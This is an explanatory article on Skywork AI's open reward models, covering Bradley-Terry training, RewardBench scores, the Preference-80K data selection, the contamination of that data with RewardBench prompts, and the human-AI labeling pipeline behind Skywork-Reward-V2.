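# Skywork-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2: open reward models and their benchmark scores

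## What a reward model does, and how the 2024 Skywork models were trained

A reward model is a program, built from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Chatbot developers want such a number because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, though most people can tell which of two replies is better. Skywork-Reward is a family of reward models from Skywork AI, the AI unit of the Chinese company Kunlun Tech. Skywork openly released its first two reward models in 2024, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. They drew attention because they reached the top of a public leaderboard after training on only about 80,000 examples, all from public sources. The 2025 series, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), uses far more data.

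Reward models are used mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect judgements about which answers are better and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models are also used for best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, say sixteen, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In both uses, the score stands in for a person's judgement, so the reward model's mistakes carry over into the answers that users see.

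The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the rejected one.

Skywork's model card for its 27B model shows the model scoring two answers to a math problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits the rest equally with her two siblings. The correct answer divides nine apples by three, giving each person three, and scores 9.1875. The wrong answer leaves Jane out, divides by two and answers four, and it scores −17.875.

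### From pairs to a score

Neither of those numbers means anything alone. Their meaning comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p and that item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If the strength is written as e^r, then r can be any number, positive or negative, and the probability becomes

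P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probability. In the apple example the difference is about 27 points, so the formula gives a probability close to 1 that the first answer is better.

Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair, that means making this quantity small:

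loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a score of 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss (with the natural logarithm) is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The strength of the correction is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Misordered pairs therefore influence the training most, and correctly ordered pairs with a wide gap hardly affect it.

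A developer can turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its final layer. That layer converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its replacement, a small "reward head", converts the state at the end of the answer into one number. The rest of the network, called the backbone, keeps what it has learned about language, mathematics and code, and training adjusts it together with the head.

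### How RewardBench arrives at a score

Comparing reward models requires pairs of answers where it is fairly clear which one is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 such pairs in four categories. Chat has 358 pairs, most of which match a good answer from a strong model with a visibly weaker one. Chat Hard has 456, many of them adversarial, with a rejected answer that is fluent but responds to a slightly different instruction. Safety has 740, covering requests that a model should refuse and 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, where refusing is the wrong answer. Reasoning has 1,431, which pair correct solutions to mathematical problems with faulty ones, and working code with buggy code, sometimes only a token or two apart.

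A pair counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score, by any margin. Random scoring would win half the time. A category's score is the share of pairs won, except in Reasoning, where the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs. The original paper also had a fifth category, drawn from older test sets and given half weight. A complaint in *Separate Scores*, a leaderboard discussion opened by Haoxiang-Wang, was that this category put models with results on it at a disadvantage, and the maintainers removed it from the default ranking. The overall score is now a plain average of the other four categories. In September 2024, Skywork's 27B model scored 95.8 on Chat, 91.4 on Chat Hard, 92.0 on Safety and 96.1 on Reasoning, for an average of 93.8.

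The headline score weights categories equally although they differ in size, so some pairs count for much more than others. One Chat pair moves the score by about 0.07 points, while one code pair moves it by little more than 0.01. If the pairs are treated as a random sample of all those that could have been in the test, a score of 93.8 has a standard error of about half a point. The error in a comparison of two models is probably somewhat smaller, since both are tested on the same pairs.

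### Choosing 80,000 pairs out of 378,000

Many developers at the time trained reward models on several hundred thousand pairs or more. Meta used about 1.5 million public pairs for Llama 2 and added 1.4 million of its own. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used fewer pairs. They pooled about 378,000 from seven public datasets and discarded nearly four fifths of them.

Three of the datasets are small and specialised. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs with human ratings for helpfulness and four other qualities, and Liu and colleagues used only pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher helpfulness rating. OffsetBias has about 8,500 pairs whose rejected answers look well made but contain specific errors. It is meant to counter biases such as a preference for long answers. WildGuardMix contains safety data. The other four datasets, all from the Magpie series, made up about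 93% of the pool.

Magpie is entirely synthetic. A chat model that receives only the marker that opens a user's turn will generate a user's question, which it can then answer. For each prompt, the Magpie data contain five answers with scores from an existing reward model called ArmoRM. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average of the two ArmoRM scores, which favors pairs where both answers are good and ignores the gap between them. Answers from Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the four models that had generated the data, often scored above answers from models with 70 billion parameters. The researchers attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from every score in the 8B model's dataset (Magpie Air) and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 70B dataset (Magpie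 Pro, Llama 3). They chose these offsets to put the score distributions in the order they wanted, and did not look for optimal values.

Using the adjusted ranking, they kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs, and the top 10% of all other pairs combined. That left 59,539 Magpie pairs, of which half are mathematics, 14% are coding, and only 794 are creative writing. The procedure nearly dropped two of the four datasets, keeping 42 of the roughly 98,000 pairs in Magpie Air and 2,030 of a similar number from Llama 3 70B.

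Liu and colleagues handled the safety data, WildGuardMix, differently. It contains prompts labeled harmful or benign and, for most prompts, several refusals and several compliant answers. They built pairs by taking the refusal as chosen when the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer as chosen when it was benign. An early version of their reward model, trained without WildGuardMix, already ranked most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so they dropped those because training on them would add little. Next they trained on all the adversarial pairs, where the prompt disguises its intent, and found on an internal validation set that general performance fell by more than safety improved. So they kept only the adversarial pairs that the early version had ranked correctly. Safety still improved, with a negligible loss in general performance. According to Skywork's model card, the 27B model scored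 the pairs for both models' training data.

This last rule is strange because it removes exactly the adversarial pairs that the model got wrong, but it can still make sense. When the model ranks a pair correctly by a narrow margin, the Bradley-Terry loss still produces a correction, so training can widen the gap. The discarded pairs may have had wrong labels, or they may have conflicted with the rest of the data. The improvement in safety fits either explanation.

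The final set, Preference-80K, has 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Origin of the answers | Origin of the labels |
|---|---:|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
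| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 42 | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |

People supplied about 17% of the labels, and ArmoRM, a reward model trained on earlier preference data, supplied 73%. The "human feedback" in RLHF therefore came mostly from another model in this case. The 27B Skywork model still scored 91.4 on Chat Hard in 2024, compared with 76.8 for ArmoRM, so Skywork's models did not simply inherit ArmoRM's weaknesses.

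### Training, and the comparison of datasets

The training recipe was ordinary. Liu and colleagues added a randomly initialized reward head to each of two existing chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it. They trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss in batches of 128 pairs, at peak learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the smaller model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger. Each model went through the data twice. Lambert describes a single pass as the usual practice, because reward models overfit easily. The dataset was small enough that two passes took only about 1,280 updates.

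To find out what the selection had achieved, Liu and colleagues trained the same two backbones on the unfiltered pool of 378,000 pairs and on a well-known public mix of about 700,000 from the RLHFlow project. These are the RewardBench scores they reported in 2024:

| Backbone and data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, public 700K mix | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
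| 8B, unfiltered 378K | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| 8B, Preference-80K | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 27B, public 700K mix | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| 27B, unfiltered 378K | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| 27B, Preference-80K | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

Most of the improvement, 4.9 of 5.6 points for the small model and 4.5 of 5.7 for the large one, comes from replacing the 700K mix with the 378K pool. Nearly all of that gain is in Chat Hard, while Chat gets worse. Liu and colleagues sum up the results as quality over quantity, but the two collections differ in their sources as well as their size, so the table supports only the narrower claim that this pool worked better overall than this mix. The OffsetBias pairs, whose rejected answers are polished but faulty, closely resemble what Chat Hard tests and may account for part of the gain, but the comparison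 doesn't isolate the effect of each source.

Comparing the 378K and 80K sets is the cleaner test of filtering, because the smaller set is a selection from the larger. Training on the smaller set raised the 8B model's score by 0.7 points and the 27B model's by 1.2, again mostly from Chat Hard. These gains are not far above the sampling error, though the improvement in both models is some evidence of a real effect. The models trained on the smaller set also received fewer updates, since two passes over 378,000 pairs at the same batch size would take about 5,900. The results cautiously suggest that Liu and colleagues could discard 78% of their pool without lowering scores on this benchmark. Even that is uncertain, because some prompts in Preference-80K overlap with RewardBench's.

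### Eight loss functions

Liu and colleagues also trained the 27B model with seven alternative loss functions to see whether any would help. Focal loss puts extra weight on pairs that the model orders wrongly or only just correctly, and a variant adds a penalty for near-ties. Hinge loss stops correcting once the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores reaches a fixed margin, while margin MSE also shrinks gaps that exceed the margin. The tempered logarithm limits how much a badly misordered pair can add to the loss. Another version divides the gap by a constant, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid. Cross-entropy pushes each chosen answer's score up and each rejected answer's score down separately, without comparing the two.

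| Loss (27B model, 2024) | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
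| Margin MSE | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Only the bottom of this table is easy to interpret. Cross-entropy has the highest Safety score but falls more than 20 points behind on Chat. A plausible reason is that a decision to refuse or comply can be judged right or wrong almost on its own, while the chosen answer in ordinary conversation is only the better of two and might well be rejected in another pair.

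The order of the top-scoring losses means very little. Plain Bradley-Terry leads the temperature version by 0.1 points, and the two are almost the same objective. The temperature version divides every score difference by a constant, which only changes the scale of the scores. The reward head can absorb that change, and RewardBench results depend only on the order of the scores. The two runs differ mainly in the path that training took, yet their Chat scores differ by 1.5 points, or five or six pairs out of 358. The same gap in Chat accounts for all of Bradley-Terry's lead over focal loss, which does as well or better in the other three categories.

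Repeated runs would show how much of this is chance. The reward head starts from random values and the training data is normally in random order, so a second run with the same recipe gives a somewhat different model. Lambert therefore advises developers to train with several random seeds and keep the best result. In other settings, the effect can be large. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the accuracy of fine-tuned language models on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points across five seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between otherwise identical runs was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error. Neither study covers reward models, so the figures may not apply to them. But if the ratio were similar for Skywork's models, the scores in the first five or six rows of the table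 would be indistinguishable.

So the experiment gives no reason to replace the simplest loss with one of these alternatives, but it does not establish that the simplest loss is the best. Other work has not settled the question either. Lambert finds no single best practice among the many modifications, and mentions that Meta added a margin term for Llama 2 and removed it for Llama 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA found a lack of evidence on whether Bradley-Terry training or direct regression on ratings works better when the two methods are trained on matched data.

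It is also unclear whether a higher RewardBench score leads to better RLHF, and more runs would not settle that. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that showing such a link was a crucial next step. A year later, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) still reported that progress in evaluation was outpacing results in use. After the release, Liu and colleagues filtered Preference-80K further, by hand and with several language models. The 27B model scored 96.3 when trained on the remaining 66,000 pairs, and 96.8 when they added 20,000 carefully selected pairs from the discarded Magpie data. They held these models back for more testing in their own RLHF pipeline because they could not tell whether the extra points reflected a better reward signal or overfitting.

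## First place on RewardBench, and the overlap with its test prompts

Skywork's original models ranked first and third on the public RewardBench leaderboard in September 2024. A month later Liu and colleagues reported first and seventh place, which belonged to retrained versions of the two models. Skywork's model card for the retrained 27B model lists it first with 94.3 and the retrained 8B model seventh with 93.1. The originals had fallen to third (93.8) and eleventh (92.5). NVIDIA's 70B reward model was second with 94.1 and would have been first without the retrained 27B model.

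Skywork retrained the models because many prompts in the original training data, now called v0.1, shared wording with prompts in RewardBench. This overlap, known as contamination, also mattered for other developers, who were already building on the same models and data.

### Models and data that others built on

The top twelve in October 2024 included five Skywork models and at least three others (QRM, URM and GPM) whose developers had started from a Skywork model or trained on Skywork's data. Later entries of this kind overtook the originals. INF-ORM, a 70B model trained on similar data, reached 95.1, and LDL-Reward, a 27B model, reached 95.0. By mid-2025 the leaderboard listed 166 reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data, and treats this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated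 since September 2024. This overlap also means that the top 20 scores are not independent results.

The best 27B model that Liu and colleagues held back scored 96.8, which would have beaten all of these. The two unreleased 8B versions scored 94.9 and 95.5, both above the released 27B model. The risk of overfitting and the 20,000 pairs added from the discarded Magpie data are both reasons for caution. The discarded data included about 22,000 pairs from Magpie Ultra, the dataset that contained most of the flagged training prompts. The published overlap counts don't cover either of the unreleased training sets.

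### Counting shared runs of words

Nathan Lambert, the first author of RewardBench, described the overlap in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, a note posted under the username natolambert. The accompanying script looks for n-grams, here runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words, that appear in both a RewardBench prompt and a training prompt. One shared run of seven words is enough for the script to mark the training prompt as contaminated.

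The count rises quickly with the length of the shared text. A stretch of L words contains L − n + 1 runs of length n. Adding these up for n from 7 to 13 gives 7L − 63, provided that L is at least 12 and no run repeats. The highest-scoring match in Lambert's note is a prompt that begins "We're gonna play a game. It's a kind of '20 Questions'" and then asks about the user's personality. Its count of 2,128 corresponds to an unbroken stretch of 313 words, which is too long to match by chance. Another match, a prompt asking the model to act as a novelist, has a count of 350, which corresponds to 59 words.

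The script reported 673 matches among RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Grouping Lambert's figures by category shows where they fall:

| RewardBench category | Prompts | Matched | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | 297 | 30% |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% |

These shares are upper limits because the script checks the Skywork data one source at a time and counts a RewardBench prompt twice if it matches in two sources. The 297 code matches probably come from only around fifty distinct problems, since RewardBench has the same 164 programming problems in six languages and each language has between 44 and 53 matches.

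Many matches may also be much weaker than the "20 Questions" one. The script flagged 5,402 training prompts, about eight for every matched test prompt. Eight near-copies of each would be surprising, so many of the flags probably come from stock phrases or common templates. The script makes such matches easier by ignoring punctuation, capitalization and one-character words, including single digits. Two arithmetic problems that differ only in their single-digit numbers can therefore match from beginning to end. The script can also miss test prompts that have been reworded. Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that a language model can easily rephrase a prompt so that no long run of words survives.

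The script compares only prompts, not answers or labels, so a match does not mean that Skywork trained on a RewardBench pair. For a matched mathematics problem, the two datasets contain different answers, and ArmoRM produced Magpie Ultra's labels. Training on Magpie's pair could still raise the test score, for instance by teaching the reward model which final result is right, or lower it if ArmoRM preferred a wrong answer.

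### Where the overlap may have come from

Magpie Ultra was an unexpected source of overlap, since Llama 3.1 405B had generated its prompts from scratch. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained the model on some of the RewardBench prompts, and that the model could then have reproduced them from memory. Liu and colleagues repeat this suspicion and say the cause remains unclear.

The suspicion is plausible but unproven, and it could be true even if Meta did not train on RewardBench. RewardBench takes most of its prompts from older collections. Some prompts in its Chat Hard category come from Alpaca, a popular training set, so a model could have learned them from ordinary training data. Llama 3.1 405B cannot explain all of the overlap, because 445 of the flagged training prompts are in other parts of the Skywork data.

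### The reissued data

Skywork removed the 4,957 flagged pairs in Magpie Ultra and released the remaining 77,016 as v0.2. It now recommends v0.2 of the data and models for any work that involves RewardBench. Liu and colleagues ran Lambert's script on both versions and on two other widely used preference datasets:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts matched | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
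| Preference-80K v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Preference-80K v0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Public 700K mix | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

The v0.2 reissue removed 92% of the flagged training prompts but only about a third of the matches on the RewardBench side, so Skywork is generous in calling it "decontaminated". Liu and colleagues describe the remaining overlap as scattered and probably benign. They may be right, but they do not report examining it prompt by prompt.

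The public 700K mix, which developers had used for earlier reward models, matches more RewardBench prompts than any version of Skywork's data, so the problem did not begin with Skywork. The overlap is a smaller share of the mix, about 2% of pairs against 6.6% for v0.1. The 27B model trained on the mix scored only 88.1, so having many matching prompts does not guarantee a high score. However, the two datasets differ in too many other ways to estimate how much the overlap affects scores.

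### Did the overlap raise the scores?

If the overlap had inflated the original scores, retraining on v0.2 should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues found the reverse:

| Model and data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 27B, v0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| Change | +0.5 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
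| 8B, v0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| Change | +0.6 | −1.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.5 |

The Skywork-Reward paper says that scores rose in every category except Chat after the overlap was removed. That is true of the 8B model, but the 27B model improved slightly on Chat and lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard. Both models improved on Reasoning, the most informative category because it contains nearly four fifths of the matches. This is fairly good evidence that the overlap did not greatly inflate the original scores, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect or that removing it made the models better.

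The data may not have been the only thing that changed. Liu and colleagues kept the same hyperparameters but used a small validation set from Magpie for early stopping, which means ending training, or keeping an earlier copy of the model, when results on held-out pairs stop improving. In describing the original training, they mention only two full passes through the data. Early stopping could have raised the scores by limiting overfitting, even if the data had stayed the same. The apple problem from the model cards fits this possibility, though a single example is weak evidence. The original 27B model's scores for the right and wrong answers differed by about 27 points, and the retrained model's by about 9. Longer training with the Bradley-Terry loss tends to widen such gaps, so stopping earlier would probably leave a smaller one.

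The gains in the average are also small. RewardBench's sampling error is about half a point, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. In an experiment on human labeling, *Skywork-Reward-V2* treats reward models within 0.6 points of each other as similar in performance, even though their scores are averages over several benchmarks, which should be steadier than a RewardBench score alone. By that standard, the original and retrained models perform similarly.

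Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 27B model's Reasoning score. None of the eight loss functions that Liu and colleagues tried on v0.1 raised it above 96.7, while the retrained model reached 98.1. They also trained on the data without the 445 remaining flagged pairs and describe the results as "virtually identical". They give no scores for this, but it is the closest thing to a repeated run and suggests that the v0.2 results were not a fluke. The improvement in Reasoning is therefore probably real, and either removing pairs from v0.1 or early stopping could have caused it.

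Liu and colleagues found no obvious difference between the contaminated prompts and the rest. They favor the removed pairs as the explanation, and suggest that many of them expressed preferences that conflict with those RewardBench measures. This could plausibly happen when all five of the answers that ArmoRM scored solve a mathematics problem correctly. Its ranking then has to rest on something else, such as style, while RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the correct solution. But ArmoRM scored 97.3 on Reasoning, so its judgements do not generally conflict with the test. Liu and colleagues leave inspecting the actual answers to future work.

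If they are right, the overlap lowered the original models' scores. The higher scores of the retrained v0.2 models would also be hard to interpret, because Skywork would have used RewardBench's prompts to find and delete training pairs that conflicted with RewardBench. That would raise scores on this test whether or not the deleted preferences were bad. On RewardBench 2, a newer test, the original models score slightly higher than the retrained ones.

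Two experiments would help show whether the overlap raised the original models' scores. The simpler one is to compare the original and retrained models separately on the matched and unmatched RewardBench prompts. If the overlap helped, the original models should do relatively better on the matched prompts, even if their overall average is lower. The other is to delete 4,957 random Magpie Ultra pairs instead of the flagged ones and train with the same early stopping, which would separate the effect of the overlap from that of the new recipe. Liu and colleagues report neither experiment. The overall averages cannot replace them, because some removed pairs may have helped on their matching test prompts while others hurt, and an average combines the two effects.

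### The flag on the leaderboard

RewardBench's maintainers kept the affected models on the leaderboard. Lambert added a warning flag to those known to have trained on the contaminated Skywork data and called the overlap unintentional. The flag depends on what developers disclose. The user arielgera opened a leaderboard discussion, *add more contaminated models to the list*, in which a maintainer questioned one proposed addition because its developer had said the model was not contaminated. Arielgera replied that the model's public page listed v0.1 as training data, and Lambert accepted the change without requiring evidence that the model's score was inflated.

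Flagging models is a reasonable way to warn readers, but it has gaps. As Lambert describes it, the flag applies to Skywork's data, so training on the 700K mix would not trigger it, even though that mix has more matched prompts. Flagging also gives developers a reason to keep their training data secret, as Wang argues, because undisclosed data can't be flagged. Wang worked on the NVIDIA model that competed with Skywork's for first place, but the point about incentives still holds. Lambert could find the overlap only because Skywork had published its data in full. Wang would prefer labels showing how open each model's weights and data are and, in the longer run, some benchmarks with private test data.

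The maintainers' longer-term response was a new test, RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so models are much less likely to have seen them already. They also found that scores on the old and new tests correlated more weakly for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They suggest that this may be a sign of "metric capture", in which developers tune their models to a particular benchmark. A developer can do this without sharing any prompts with the test, by trying several training sets and keeping whichever scores best, and n-gram matching cannot detect it.

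## How Reward-V2 was built from 40 million preference pairs

By 2025 the Skywork team believed that open reward models had stopped improving because public preference data was too narrow, too dependent on labels from language models and too rarely checked. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the team compared 31 leading open models and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably bring better scores on newer benchmarks. Other developers had tried new loss functions and architectures on the same Gemma backbone as Skywork's 27B model, but none of those variants beat the v0.2 model's average over seven benchmarks.

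The Skywork team trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them together. The best single-dataset model averaged 69.4 across the seven benchmarks, and the combined model averaged 68.9. Skywork's 8B v0.2 model had already averaged 69.1 with only 77,000 selected pairs. Combining the public datasets therefore did not help, but that left open whether better labels on the same data would. The team built a two-stage pipeline to find out. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the resulting paper for 2026 under a new title, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

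The team built Skywork-Reward-V2 from SynPref-40M, a pool of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models, and more than 95% are in English. Requests for information make up 40% of the pool, coding 33%, and mathematics 7.5%. The team first tried to generate new answers to the collected prompts but lacked the resources to do so at this scale. It therefore kept the existing answers and concentrated on deciding which labels to trust.

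### Stage 1: people label a little, language models label more

Stage 1 started from Preference-80K v0.2 and gathered about a million pairs over eight rounds. Before anyone judged a pair, language models described it in five parts: the task type, whether the preference is objective or subjective, how controversial it is, what the user probably wants from a good answer, and a guideline for choosing between the two answers. For a question about the date of a treaty, the guideline might be to check the date before considering the style. People who reviewed 500 of these descriptions accepted 96% of the task types and 87% of the objectivity labels, and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

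Human annotators then produced the gold labels. They had to use a search engine when a pair depended on facts, and have a language model run the code when it depended on whether a program worked. They could also consult the strongest chatbots available, but were not allowed to let one make the decision. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair the annotator could not decide. This makes the labels more consistent but skews the gold data towards questions with clear answers. The team acknowledges that the protocol may miss minority preferences.

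Each round then had three steps. In the first, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels, which came from language models, and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, the reward model gave a Bradley-Terry probability p for the answer the person chose. The model agreed with the person if p was above 0.5.

The second step used those results to decide which new pairs to label. The team converted each pair's conversation and description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a computer could find similar pairs in the unlabeled pool. The number of similar pairs to retrieve, k, followed a simple rule:

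k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.85 points above the rejected one. Then p is about 0.7, 8 × 0.3 is 2.4, and the rule retrieves three pairs. At p = 0.95 it retrieves one. There is a jump at the boundary, since a pair that the model gets narrowly wrong brings in eight new pairs and one that it gets narrowly right brings in only four. The labeling effort therefore goes mostly to the kinds of pair where the current model fails.

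In the third step, language models labeled the retrieved pairs. For each pair, the team searched the gold data for similar examples and put up to eight of them in the prompt, with their human labels. Several language models judged the pair, each more than once and with the two answers in random order. The team combined each model's repeated judgements, then combined the results across models, so that no single model's bias would decide the label. The new silver labels went into the training data for the next round.

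To see how well this worked, the team relabeled its gold data in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Labeling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

The retrieved examples help a lot, especially on subjective pairs. The comparison with unaided people favors the method, because the people who made the gold labels had help from search engines and chatbots, and a method that also uses language models has an advantage in reproducing those labels.

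### Stage 2: filtering the rest without people

That left about 39 million pairs, far too many to label even by machine. Stage 2 used the pairs' existing labels and tried to identify the correct ones. The team trained a second reward model, the gold model, on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if the gold model agreed with its existing label and either the best Stage 1 reward model or the language-model judges did too.

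This order saves money because a reward model needs only one quick pass over each answer. The two reward models can therefore check every pair, and the expensive judges are needed only for pairs where the Stage 1 model's prediction differs from the label. About 5 million pairs passed without a new description or label. After both stages, the team had curated 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

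The discarded pairs were also useful. If the filter rejects a label because the "rejected" answer is the better one, swapping the two labels is enough to correct the pair. The team trained an experimental version of its largest model, with "40M" in the version's name, on these reversed pairs and the 26 million pairs that were kept. According to the code page for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, about a third of that version's 40 million training pairs have reversed labels.

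People who checked random samples agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those that it reversed. When the team used the original 8B Skywork model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%, so the new reward models were much better at identifying bad labels. A 14% disagreement rate across the whole curated set would still mean about 3.6 million pairs, though not all of those would be mistakes, since people also disagree with one another. The team did not have the budget to thoroughly check the reversed pairs, and it recommends the 40M model only for research and other non-production uses.

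### What the human labels cost

Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project, with unpaid help from some of the paper's authors. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to annotate and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The group produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months.

The stated pace implies about 80,000 to 120,000 human labels, at a cost of roughly $8,000 to $82,000. That would be less than half a percent of the final data. Elsewhere the team says only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, which it describes as a couple of percent. Either way, a university group could afford the human labeling, though it would have more trouble getting the 64 high-end GPUs used for training.

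The team also gives a sample $50,000 budget for developers who want to repeat the approach. Half pays for 50,000 gold labels at $0.50 each. The other half is meant to cover 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each and several million Stage 2 pairs at $0.01 each, but the silver labels alone would use it up. The example is still a fair guide to relative prices, with a human label costing ten times as much as a guided machine label and fifty times as much as a Stage 2 check.

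### Which parts of the pipeline mattered

Most of the evidence comes from an earlier version of the data with 16 million pairs. The team trained reward models on the data available after each round, with and without curation. It also ran a cheaper version of Stage 1 in which the best reward model and the language models did all the filtering, with no human labels to guide the judges. These are the average benchmark scores after eight rounds:

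| Training data | No human guidance | With human guidance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filtered pairs | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Filtered pairs plus reversed ones | 74.5 | 83.0 |

Training on the same pairs without curation gave 72.2, barely above the 70.0 from the uncurated seed data. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in Stage 2 did not help. These results are the best support for the team's diagnosis, because the same answers became much more useful once the labels improved.

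The team emphasises the gap of 8 to 9 points between its full recipe and the version without human guidance. With filtering alone, guidance adds 4.8 points. About half of the gap depends on reversing labels, which adds 4 points with guidance and almost nothing without it, presumably because an unguided filter often reverses labels that were right. The guided version was also trained on the gold pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of showing human examples to the language models.

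In smaller experiments on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which the team says could be chance. Adding similar gold examples to the prompt raised the average by 0.9 points over machine labeling without them. Human curation raised the average by 2.3 points.

But human judgement by itself did not do much. In another comparison the same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0:

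| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The written descriptions as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The gain from plain annotation is within the 0.6 points that the team counts as similar performance, so it could easily be noise. The gain from the full protocol can't be explained as noise. People seem to have helped mainly by checking things with good tools and clear instructions, and much less by having better first impressions than a language model.

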